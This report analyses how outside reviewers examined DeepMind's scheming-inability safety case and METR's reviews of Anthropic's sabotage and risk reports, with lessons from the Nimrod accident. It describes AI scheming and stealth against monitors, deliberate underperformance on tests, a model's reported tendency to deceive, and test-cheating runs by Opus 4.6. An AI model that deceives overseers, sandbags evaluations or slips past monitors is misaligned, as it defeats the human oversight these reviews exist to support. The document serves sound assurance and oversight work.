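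For the logic check, two members each took one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. Their published list has 20 defeaters, ten of them labelled as already noted by DeepMind. DeepMind had acknowledged, for example, that AI systems act faster than people and that its human comparison scores were few and noisy. It still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable. By reading carefully, a novice can find doubts that a developer has disclosed and left unresolved, but insisting on an answer takes some confidence.

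### Accidents as counter-examples

DeepMind's case for the stealth threshold depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, the usual checks failed to stop a mistake from reaching an important system, and causing the harm took no great skill at concealment.

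These examples are weaker than they look. Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike's exceeds it, but DeepMind could reply that even a very expensive computer failure does not "significantly harm humanity". Both events were also accidents, so they show that checks can miss a disastrous change, but not how much skill it would take to plan one and get it past colleagues.

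The reviewers mention a better example, the French bank Société Générale, only in passing. In 2008 the bank discovered that Jérôme Kerviel, a fairly junior trader, had hidden enormous bets behind fictitious trades. Closing the bets cost the bank €4.9 billion. Kerviel deliberately deceived the bank's overseers, as a scheming model would, and the loss was well above the threshold.

The team also read the sources DeepMind cited. DeepMind's diagram gives "expert consensus" as evidence that severe harm requires basic situational awareness. Neither of the two works cited for this establishes a minimum level, and one also discusses failures that involve no situational awareness. For the claim about human oversight, the diagram lists "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. Checking sources this way requires little technical knowledge, and a new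 reviewer could do it in the first week.

### How much the test results proved

Two members of the outside team weighed the test results using the reasoning behind likelihood ratios, but they published no numbers and used verbal grades ranging from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They thought that any figures would be too subjective, that the tests overlapped, and that the main dispute was whether the tasks resembled real deployment.

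The outside reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the broader claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They rated the narrow and broad claims about situational awareness the same way, and the safety case needs the broad claim in both cases.

The reviewers found only two of the five stealth tasks persuasive. In one, the model has to cover up its misconduct from start to finish, and in the other it has to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor misses it. The customer support task is harder to interpret because a model could fail it through bad planning. In another task, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected, which the reviewers counted as weak evidence against DeepMind's case.

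Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests require the model to notice that it has to change a settings file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. If failing one test is 1.5 times as likely for a model without situational awareness as for a model with it, eleven independent failures would give a combined ratio of about 86, while three would give about 3.4. A reviewer who treated all eleven tests as independent would therefore be far too confident that the model lacks situational awareness.

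### Counter-cases

Finally, the team wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. A counter-case does not try to prove that the model is dangerous. The idea came from earlier CAE guidance that Bloomfield had co-written. The team brainstormed possible arguments and developed the three most promising in the same form as a safety case, so that DeepMind could in principle answer them claim by claim.

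- **Evaluations.** The tests cannot establish that the model lacks the two abilities. It may have underperformed on purpose, the tasks are too narrow, and DeepMind relies almost entirely on one kind of evidence.
- **Human oversight.** DeepMind does not specify who checks the AI's work, how fast they can step in or who can shut it down. AI may produce more work than people can review, and reviewers may get tired or trust it too much.
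- **Product testing alone.** Tests describe one version of a model at one time. They give no assurance about later updates, the integrity of the testing software, the competence of the safety staff, or whether anybody could veto a release for safety reasons.

A counter-case is easier to write than a safety case because it only has to refute one necessary step. The reviewers' counter-case about evaluations makes six separate arguments, and they regard any one of them, if strong enough, as sufficient to defeat DeepMind's claim. One is that systems capable of severe harm must typically be shown to have a failure probability of about one in a billion, which no known method can establish by observing behaviour alone. A tester would indeed need about three billion trials without a failure to put a 95% upper bound of one in a billion on the failure rate.

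But that objection would defeat every safety case built on behavioural tests, so it doesn't help a decision-maker compare two of them. The counter-case about oversight is more useful because DeepMind could answer it, for instance by planting sabotage in code and measuring how often its staff catch it. Government reviewers should separate objections that a developer could address from those that rule out the whole approach. The first kind justifies sending the document back, while the second raises a policy question that should not be settled in the review of a single model.

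Google has since partly answered the complaint that DeepMind could not rule out deliberate underperformance. It checked transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's tests and found several in which the model recognised that its environment was artificial, but none in which it held back. This is some evidence that the model did not underperform deliberately, though checking transcripts would miss underperformance that left no sign in them.

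### Which steps were worth the time

Two of the reviewers weighed the evidence with confirmation measures. They found that this forced them to examine the tests from several angles, but the outputs "were not directly useful". They recommend it if time permits. The close reading it required probably contributed to one of the review's best findings, that nine of the eleven awareness tests are nearly the same.

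The team skipped two planned steps. It did not check whether DeepMind had correctly applied established theories, because DeepMind cited none, and it did not assess overall confidence, because too many defeaters were unresolved.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues put a lot of work into drawing the system model and tracing routes to harm, much of it to replace documents the developer should have supplied. They say that with closer contact with the developer, they could have rejected the safety case on grounds they discovered very early and asked for the missing material. They still recommend that reviewers do some of this analysis before they see the developer's version, so that its assumptions don't limit what they look for. A government team could do both by spending a week on a first reading, sending the developer a list of missing material, and sketching its own routes to harm while it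 waits.

The review was also slow compared with the pace of releases. DeepMind meant its argument to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, and a three-month review would use up most of that time. Six people working one day a week for 13 weeks put in 78 working days, so the same team could put in the same hours in 13 days working full time. Speed matters because the model's safety depends on its lacking certain abilities, some of which the developer is trying to build. Better situational awareness makes an AI agent more useful, and the planning that stealth requires also helps with ordinary work.

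By the time the review appeared, Google had repeated the tests on newer models. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on the next version, criticizes Google for reporting gains in this area and judging the model too inconsistent to reach the company's threshold without giving details. Outsiders cannot tell from such a summary how much longer the inability argument will hold.

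### What the first reading suggests about training

The most useful result for training reviewers, reported in an appendix, is that the members' combined notes from the first reading already contained many of the problems the team later developed in detail. The number of problems each member spotted "was clearly correlated" with experience of AI, evaluations and safety assurance.

The paper gives no scores, and with only six people, a rank correlation would have to be almost perfect, about 0.89, to pass the usual test of statistical significance. It is also unclear which kind of experience helped. If it was experience of evaluations, a government could move some of its testers into reviewing after a short course, but if it was years of safety engineering, the government would have to recruit from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team could have learned more by having everyone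 read DeepMind's paper both before and after studying the method.

At the end of the project, the team reread its first notes and found four significant points that the structured work had not developed. One was that DeepMind tested whether the model could scheme, not whether it was inclined to. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes experiments that test later models for this inclination. In one experiment, the model reviews an upgrade to software that detects scheming, and a misaligned model would have a reason to undo the upgrade. The other three points were that a model may be only partly able to scheme, that it needs no stealth if the monitoring does not work, and that DeepMind's argument may not really be about inability.

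The last of these is fundamental. Whether a model is too clumsy to evade its overseers depends on the overseers, so a claim that it is too clumsy is partly a claim about the company's controls. At least one member noticed this on first reading, but the team did not pursue it during the six weeks of structured analysis that followed. Comparing a draft report with the reviewers' first notes would take an afternoon and could catch points dropped in this way.

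Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose a workshop for new teams whose members know AI safety but have never reviewed a safety case. Experienced teams could skip it. The team leader chooses background material, which members study alone and then discuss. An outside expert in safety cases presents examples of earlier reviews. The team then reviews a small, narrow safety case that another team has already reviewed, and compares its methods and findings with the other team's.

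Nobody has reported testing this workshop, but it would give trainees the prompt feedback that live reviews seldom provide. Its weakness is that the earlier team's answers are only opinions, so trainees should get credit for finding serious flaws that team missed and should lose nothing for omitting trivial complaints about notation.

DeepMind's safety case is longer than the exercise the reviewers had in mind, but one branch of it would now make good training material. An instructor could hide the list of 20 defeaters and ask trainees to write their own. The ten that DeepMind had already disclosed should count separately, because trainees can copy them from its paper, which makes the other ten a better test of judgement.

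### How far to trust the review

The study covered one review of one safety case, with no second team using a different method or none, so it is impossible to tell how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. The reviewers credit the method with helping them find important problems, yet they report in their appendix that many of those problems were evident in the unstructured first reading. Both can be true, because members had studied the method the week before and the later steps turned vague suspicions into specific findings. But Bloomfield, one of the method's inventors, helped design the study and write the paper, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence than the team's own assessment.

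The team also set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy. The reviewers recommend this attitude to counter the developer's confirmation bias, but it can bias a review the other way. They still credit DeepMind with a clear argument, thoughtful tests and the decision to publish them, and describe the gaps as typical of the field.

A more serious complaint is that the reviewers judged a research paper by the standards of a release decision. They acknowledge using those standards and say they could not tell which kind of document it was. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, supports DeepMind on this point. It describes the thresholds for misalignment as exploratory and for illustration only, and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

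In practice, Google relied on the scheming inability argument when assessing its models. The public summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety tests cited it. When outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency to deceive in certain limited circumstances, Google used the argument to dismiss this worrying result about a model it was releasing. It concluded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. It was therefore reasonable to hold the argument to a strict standard, even if the original paper was only research.

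Google has since made the link to decisions formal. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the date on the review, sets a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. If a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company. If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, Google deems the risk acceptable. The framework does not name the tests Google will use to decide whether a model has reached a level, and it requires a safety case only at its higher, critical levels. Google could therefore start using a model that passes the stealth tests without anyone writing the kind of argument the reviewers examined.

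DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review, so outsiders don't know which of the 20 defeaters it accepts. The reviewers worried that public criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases. They suggest that any safety case supporting a release list the company as its author, rather than individual employees, so that criticism is easier to give and receive. When some evidence must stay secret, they want developers to disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access.

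## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks, carried out three reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A risk report is a developer's own written assessment of the risk from its models. METR could question Anthropic and see some of its private evidence, whereas the outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's safety case had to work from published documents. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion each time, but its opinion of the reasoning got worse, and by the third review it thought the evidence was too weak to establish the conclusion.

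### The pilot report

Anthropic wrote its first risk report as practice. Its safety policy committed it to writing something similar for any model that passed a certain capability threshold, but no model had yet passed it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that they avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it met a limit fixed in advance. The work took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people, according to Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025).

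The subject is sabotage, meaning "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. It relied on three general claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
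- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic then considered nine ways a model could cause a catastrophe, such as by sabotaging safety research or corrupting the training data of future models. It did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe, because its researchers did not understand these routes well enough to agree on a number. METR agreed that the risk was "very low", but one side could have meant one in a thousand and the other could have meant one in a million.

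METR's official review ran from 20 August to 26 October 2025. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR split Anthropic's argument into 16 claims and judged, for each one, whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly and fully, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. The last judgement needs to be recorded separately because a reviewer may believe a claim for reasons the developer never gave.

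Several of METR's objections were that Anthropic's evidence had little bearing on its claims. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's vulnerability to trick prompts as a sign of limited competence. METR replied that this was barely any evidence about whether the model could carry out a long task, much as a skilled accountant may still fall for a telephone scam. Anthropic also cited, as reassurance, two exercises in which auditors found flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The planted flaws were common and easy to trigger, so finding them showed little about whether the auditors would find rare or subtle ones.

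METR mainly objected to the word "complex" in the second claim. Anthropic had evidence that Opus 4 could not conceal complex schemes, but it also relied on the claim for simple matters, such as whether the model could recognise a test without writing that down. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found that it also moved from a narrow claim to a broad one. METR still thought serious sabotage unlikely, given Opus 4's limited abilities and people's experience with earlier models.

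An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. Anthropic's revisions account for much of the drop, though METR also added some new issues.

### An answer that turned out to be wrong

Early in the review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. One assumption was that no training had quietly reduced the model's performance in the areas under test. Another was that Anthropic was withholding nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the company's answers, which gave anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object.

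Several assumptions concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic treated the lack of sinister reasoning there as evidence that Opus 4 had no sinister aims. This evidence is weaker if training discouraged the model from writing such reasoning down. Anthropic first answered that any such training pressure was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

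Anthropic revised its report and acknowledged "internal miscommunications" that had become clear only because of METR's questions. It also said working with METR had sped up some changes in its practices. This response is the best evidence from the three reviews that external review is worth the effort.

It is also a reason to be wary of written answers. Nothing suggests that Anthropic lied, and people at the company apparently believed the first answer. A reviewer who filed the checklist without following up would have relied on that answer too. Follow-up questions should therefore ask for amounts and records, which are harder to give from habit than a yes or no.

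METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. One interview is a very weak check. If a fifth of the relevant staff knew of a problem, a randomly chosen interviewee would not know about it four times out of five. METR would need 14 interviews for a 95% chance of reaching someone who knew, and that assumes random selection, whereas these interviewees could be volunteers.

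### Internal and external reviewers of the same report

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the pilot report at the same time. The team's head explains in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that the company's safety policy mandates internal review. Bowman said that the team had the same information as the report's writers, checked its facts and analyzed many of the results itself.

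Bowman and colleagues report that in both reviews METR endorsed Anthropic's estimate of the risk, doubted some of the arguments and evidence, and suggested improvements for later reports. They largely agreed with METR, though not with every concern.

The two reviews differed most clearly on the mistake about training pressure, which Anthropic says came to light only through METR's questions. The internal team was closer to the people who knew the answer, but colleagues may not think to question an assumption everyone there shares. METR, as an outsider, could not directly verify the estimates it received of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR also had no financial relationship with Anthropic, whereas the internal reviewers worked there.

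Comparing two reviews of the same document can also help estimate how many problems both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. A standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The teams have found 25 different problems between them, so the estimate implies that both missed about five.

The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that all the problems were equally easy to find. METR received a draft of the internal review soon after it started, which could have drawn its attention to the same points. Any extra overlap between the two reviews' findings would make the report look more thoroughly checked than it was. A government that commissions two reviews should keep the teams apart until both have handed in their lists.

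### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

The second review was faster. METR received Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026 and returned a draft review two weeks later. METR had the full text, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and asked for more information on over two dozen points.

Anthropic again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Much of Anthropic's argument depends on its claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the alignment assessment, a collection of tests and investigations meant to reveal them. METR accepted that Anthropic had found no evidence of such goals but marked itself "uncertain" about whether the model could have hidden them, which makes the lack of evidence less reassuring.

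METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, which suggested there might be more. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. Reviewers who only read documents would not have had these observations to compare with the developer's account.

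Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's objections. METR kept these in its review and labelled them "resolved by private correspondence", so readers can see that an objection existed but often not how Anthropic answered it. Other answers only reduced METR's concern. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded power-seeking. METR learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people at Anthropic had given the remaining tasks a basic check. After hearing this and seeing more of the scan's results, METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

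In another exchange, Anthropic disclosed that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated a worrying ability. METR became slightly less worried about the ability and slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed mistakes. A trainee might easily draw only the first of these conclusions.

METR also noticed that Anthropic's new report left out an assumption that one of its arguments still depended on. The pilot report had depended on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, since such a company might have weaker safeguards. Reviewers could catch such omissions by keeping a list of a developer's assumptions and checking it against each new report.

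Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, which allowed METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published a review of each version. METR (2026) recommends the earlier review because it covers the report as METR first received it. Keeping both reviews preserves a record of how good the developer's work was before outsiders helped improve it. A pair of report versions would also make a good exercise, in which trainees review the first and then check which of their objections the second addresses.

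### A survey of 16 employees

The third review, published in May 2026, covered the section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on the danger that a model could automate research and development. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low, because Opus 4.6 could not yet easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

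METR worked on the review from 6 March to 27 April and obtained the survey questions, an internal review and summaries of Anthropic's conversations with some respondents. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it found several problems with the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If every respondent had privately put the chance at 45%, the result would have looked the same.
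- Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, and then counted all of them as saying the model fell short.
- One of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50%, after follow-up, and one missing answer.
- The survey opened by telling staff that it would help to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the key question asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

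METR, which had only summaries to go by, saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five. But checking only the alarming answers can lower the estimate but not raise it, even if everyone is scrupulous. Some of the other 11 might also have misunderstood the question, and talking to them might have raised the estimate.

The missing answer also shows how a review can miss errors. In March, METR criticised the follow-up but stated that all five people had changed their answers. It learned that this was wrong only when it returned to the same survey for the third review.

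Anthropic's reasoning also had gaps. It argued only that the model could not fully automate research. METR objected that progress could speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction. Anthropic also assumed, without argument, that automation would become dangerous in AI research before any other field. METR thought this assumption was probably right but said it lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to judge.

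METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own test results and because nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a whole field after months of public use. The lack of such reports is fairly good evidence, since many people had reasons to try it and to announce success. Public use is weaker evidence about sabotage, because a model concealing dangerous goals could also behave well for months. Reviewers who have to advise before a release will not have evidence from public use.

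METR calls an issue "critical" only if the issue makes it significantly disagree with the developer's conclusion. Its harshest review contains no critical issues, because METR believed the conclusion for reasons other than the developer's argument. A minister who skimmed that review for the word "critical" would miss its main finding. A government team should grade the argument by itself and record separately whether it believes the conclusion.

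METR again produced two versions of its review. In the updated one, it dropped the objection about the missing answer because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. Crediting a correction before it appears is risky, but METR also published its review of the uncorrected section and recommends that readers use that one.

### Four tests for redactions

Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep some details of its work secret, but readers cannot tell from a blacked-out line whether the reason is good. Anthropic therefore asks internal and external reviewers to comment on its redactions. METR used four tests:

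- Scope: what kind of material did the developer remove, and how much?
- Justification: do the reasons it gave in public fit what it removed?
- Balance: has it struck a reasonable balance between its own interests and the public's interest in transparency?
- Materiality: does any of the hidden text bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the developer?

The redactions in the pilot report were small, and METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked them all. The only redacted details material to METR's assessment were how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold these details but asked it to tell readers what kind of information it had shared with METR, and Anthropic did so. METR thought all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report were reasonable, but it suggested a more accurate label for one and said that Anthropic could publish part of another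 with little downside.

These tests apply only to text that a developer wrote and then removed. Anthropic answered many of METR's questions in private messages, and METR did not assess whether those answers belonged in the report. The R&D section relied heavily on unpublished evidence but had no redactions for METR to judge. A developer could pass all four tests by leaving sensitive evidence out of its report from the start.

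METR partly makes up for this by trying to mark which of its conclusions depend on non-public evidence. It went further in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), its own assessment of four developers, by stating that no redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions except where noted. Government reviewers could put the same statement at the top of every public summary for which it is true.

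### Statements that METR had to trust

When METR announced the pilot review, it said it had needed to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. The estimates of computing power are one example. Another is the conversations about the survey, which METR knew only from Anthropic's summaries.

Anthropic also had some control over publication. Under a nondisclosure agreement, it checked the pilot review for confidential information and asked for no changes. For the two reviews in 2026, it had a general right to veto publication, which it never used. METR could tell people that a review was under way, so a veto would have been embarrassing. METR reworded its description of one minor issue in the second review to reveal less about how Anthropic trained the model. METR said it wanted future agreements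 to allow redactions but no veto.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far an audit depends on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 is the peak of current practice. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out deception serious enough to affect the findings.

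The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It appeared three months after the pilot review and still treated AAL-2 as a goal, which implies that the review reached AAL-1 at most. The two later reviews used much the same methods, so they probably reached no higher.

Several contributors to the paper work at METR and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. The scale is still useful, because reviewers could print "AAL-1" on the first page of a government review to warn a minister that the findings could be wrong if the company had misled them.

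### Reviewers inside the company

Anthropic has since given METR much deeper access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

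OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Delays may matter more than redactions, because a review published after a release can't influence that release.

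An embedded reviewer with broad access could read the original survey answers instead of a summary, or ask the engineers how they trained the model. The reviewer could also come across problems that nobody had thought to ask about, whereas METR's checklist worked because it happened to include the right question about training pressure. Embedded review could come close to AAL-2, but a company determined to deceive might still hide something from six people.

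Reviewers who work inside a company may gradually adopt their colleagues' assumptions, which is a weakness of internal review. METR also now needs the goodwill of both companies to keep its access, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to theirs. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also recommend standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

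Voluntary review may also be missing when the risk is higher. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an external review of the report, but had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

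### What a government team could copy

Much of METR's technique needs no legal powers. Officials could draw up a table of claims, send a checklist, press for records, label the conclusions that depend on private evidence, and publish reviews of the first and revised versions of a report. A government's weapons and cybersecurity specialists could also judge the questions that METR left open.

If a government reviewer rejects a claim because of classified intelligence, the developer may never learn why and cannot correct a mistake. Someone outside the review team who is cleared to see the evidence could apply the four redaction tests to the government's own secrets.

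A public body should not let the company under review veto its findings, because nobody would then regard the body as independent. METR's current terms with Anthropic are a better model, especially if the government always states how many redactions the company required. Governments also have conflicts of interest that METR does not. They may buy the developer's products or hope that it will build data centres in their country, and their reviewers should disclose any such conflicts.

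Government reviewers may find the frankness of these exchanges harder to copy. METR cannot fine Anthropic or block a release, so an employee who admits a mistake to METR runs less risk than one who admits it to a regulator. If officials have such powers, or may soon get them, a developer could send every answer through its lawyers. Officials may also have a legal duty to release records, give reasons for their decisions or act on a danger they discover. They should explain these duties before asking any questions, because a developer that learns of them after giving an awkward answer is unlikely to be as open again.

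A government would also need to start earlier than METR did. METR finished all three reviews after the models were in public use. Even the quick draft on Opus 4.6 took two weeks, and the team had already spent months on a similar argument. The checklist does not require a finished risk report, so reviewers could send it while the developer is still testing the model and use the answers to decide whom to interview first.

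## What reviewers miss, from the Nimrod aircraft to peer review experiments

On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. The crew had no way to reach the fire, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had come into contact with a very hot air duct, a danger that had been in the aircraft's design for decades. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) had a safety case for the Nimrod, completed the year before, that should have identified this danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a safety case prepared with proper care would have prevented the accident.

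### How an unfinished safety case passed three checks

The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of the safety case. An MOD project team was supposed to check the work and finish it, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlap, and both include the fire hazard at the duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

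The project team could have discovered this by reading BAE's reports carefully, but it had given the task to a fairly junior person with too little supervision. After accepting the work, the team rated the outstanding hazards itself and called the duct fire "Tolerable". QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting and later approved BAE's work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

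The review blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the task became showing from old documents that the aircraft was safe, instead of looking for gaps in its safety. The project team probably saw an open hazard as unfinished paperwork, and "Tolerable" as a natural rating for something that had not yet caused a disaster. QinetiQ's staff had little reason to read reports whose conclusion they already believed. But the assumption does not explain everything, since BAE kept quiet on purpose and the MOD was going through years of reorganisation while trying to cut costs by a fifth.

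Thirty years of flying was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If the yearly chance of such a fire had been constant, 30 years without one would give a 95% upper bound of about 9.5% on that chance. But British Aerospace fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, so by 2004 the fleet had flown with it for about 15 years, which raises the bound to about 18%. The record was therefore compatible with losing an aircraft every five or six years. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, but nobody considered what this meant for the safety case.

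Three checks protect much less when they fail for the same reason. Suppose each has a 20% chance of missing a hazard. If the checks are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If everyone involved makes the same assumption and misses the same hazards, all three miss it 20% of the time, which is no better than a single check.

### Errors that close reading would not reveal

Even a careful reader might have missed some of the mistakes, because the safety case contained false statements about the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists several:

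- The safety case credited the area where the fire started with a fire detection and suppression system. It had neither.
- It claimed that the hot duct was in use only while the engines were starting. In fact, crews used it routinely throughout flights to supply extra air conditioning.
- It relied on insulation to keep the duct's surface cooler, but the insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places.
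- It put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours. The RAF had recorded 30 such leaks a year in 1988.

At one leak per million hours, 30 leaks a year would require about 3,400 aircraft flying day and night. The discrepancy is smaller if the estimate was for a single coupling, since each aircraft has many, but anyone who compared the estimate with the maintenance records would have seen something was wrong. A mechanic could have corrected most of the list from memory. But none of the staff at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

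A claim in an AI safety case, such as "staff review all flagged conversations", may likewise fit the argument logically and still be untrue. The reviewer should ask the staff who do this work how many flagged conversations they read last week and what happened to the rest.

The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod with a butcher whose products caused a food poisoning outbreak. The butcher's written food safety plan listed quality awards that did not exist and had meat cooling faster than is physically possible. It also left out the handling of bought-in products, which caused the outbreak. The inspectors missed all of this. A rough calculation would have exposed the false cooling claim, but an inspector who checks only that a plan exists would not do one.

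Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector, Major Holden, who told an earlier inquiry that safety case auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The safety researcher Tim Kelly has similarly complained that organisations recognise that writing a safety case takes skill but often overlook the skill of criticising one. The Military Aviation Authority now repeats his complaint in its guidance.

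### Two readers of three safety arguments

The Nimrod's reviewers failed mainly because they did not read what they were reviewing. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, provide some evidence about people who do read the arguments. They collected eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that non-specialists could follow. Two of the researchers, both with some knowledge of logic, separately read each argument and marked reasoning they thought was faulty. They then met and agreed which comments identified real fallacies.

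The first argument, nine pages of diagrams, supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. One reader found 15 fallacies and the other found 18. They found 29 in total, but only four were the same. Even that overlap overstates their agreement, because the argument repeated one bad inference many times. One reader marked it every time, and the other marked only the first few. If this inference counts once, the readers found 15 different fallacies, with only one or two in common.

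The second argument was for a radioactive waste store in Swiss clay that has to remain safe for at least ten million years. One reader found nothing wrong with it. The other reported three problems, but one turned out to be valid reasoning. In the third argument, a preliminary study of air traffic control across Europe, one reader reported ten fallacies and the other reported eight, with four in common.

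In the third argument, both readers caught a fallacy that is likely to appear in AI safety cases too. The argument was that the whole airspace would be safe because each region of it was. It left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to a colleague in the next region. A developer makes the same mistake if it shows that a model, a monitoring system and a team of human checkers each perform well alone but doesn't examine how work passes between them.

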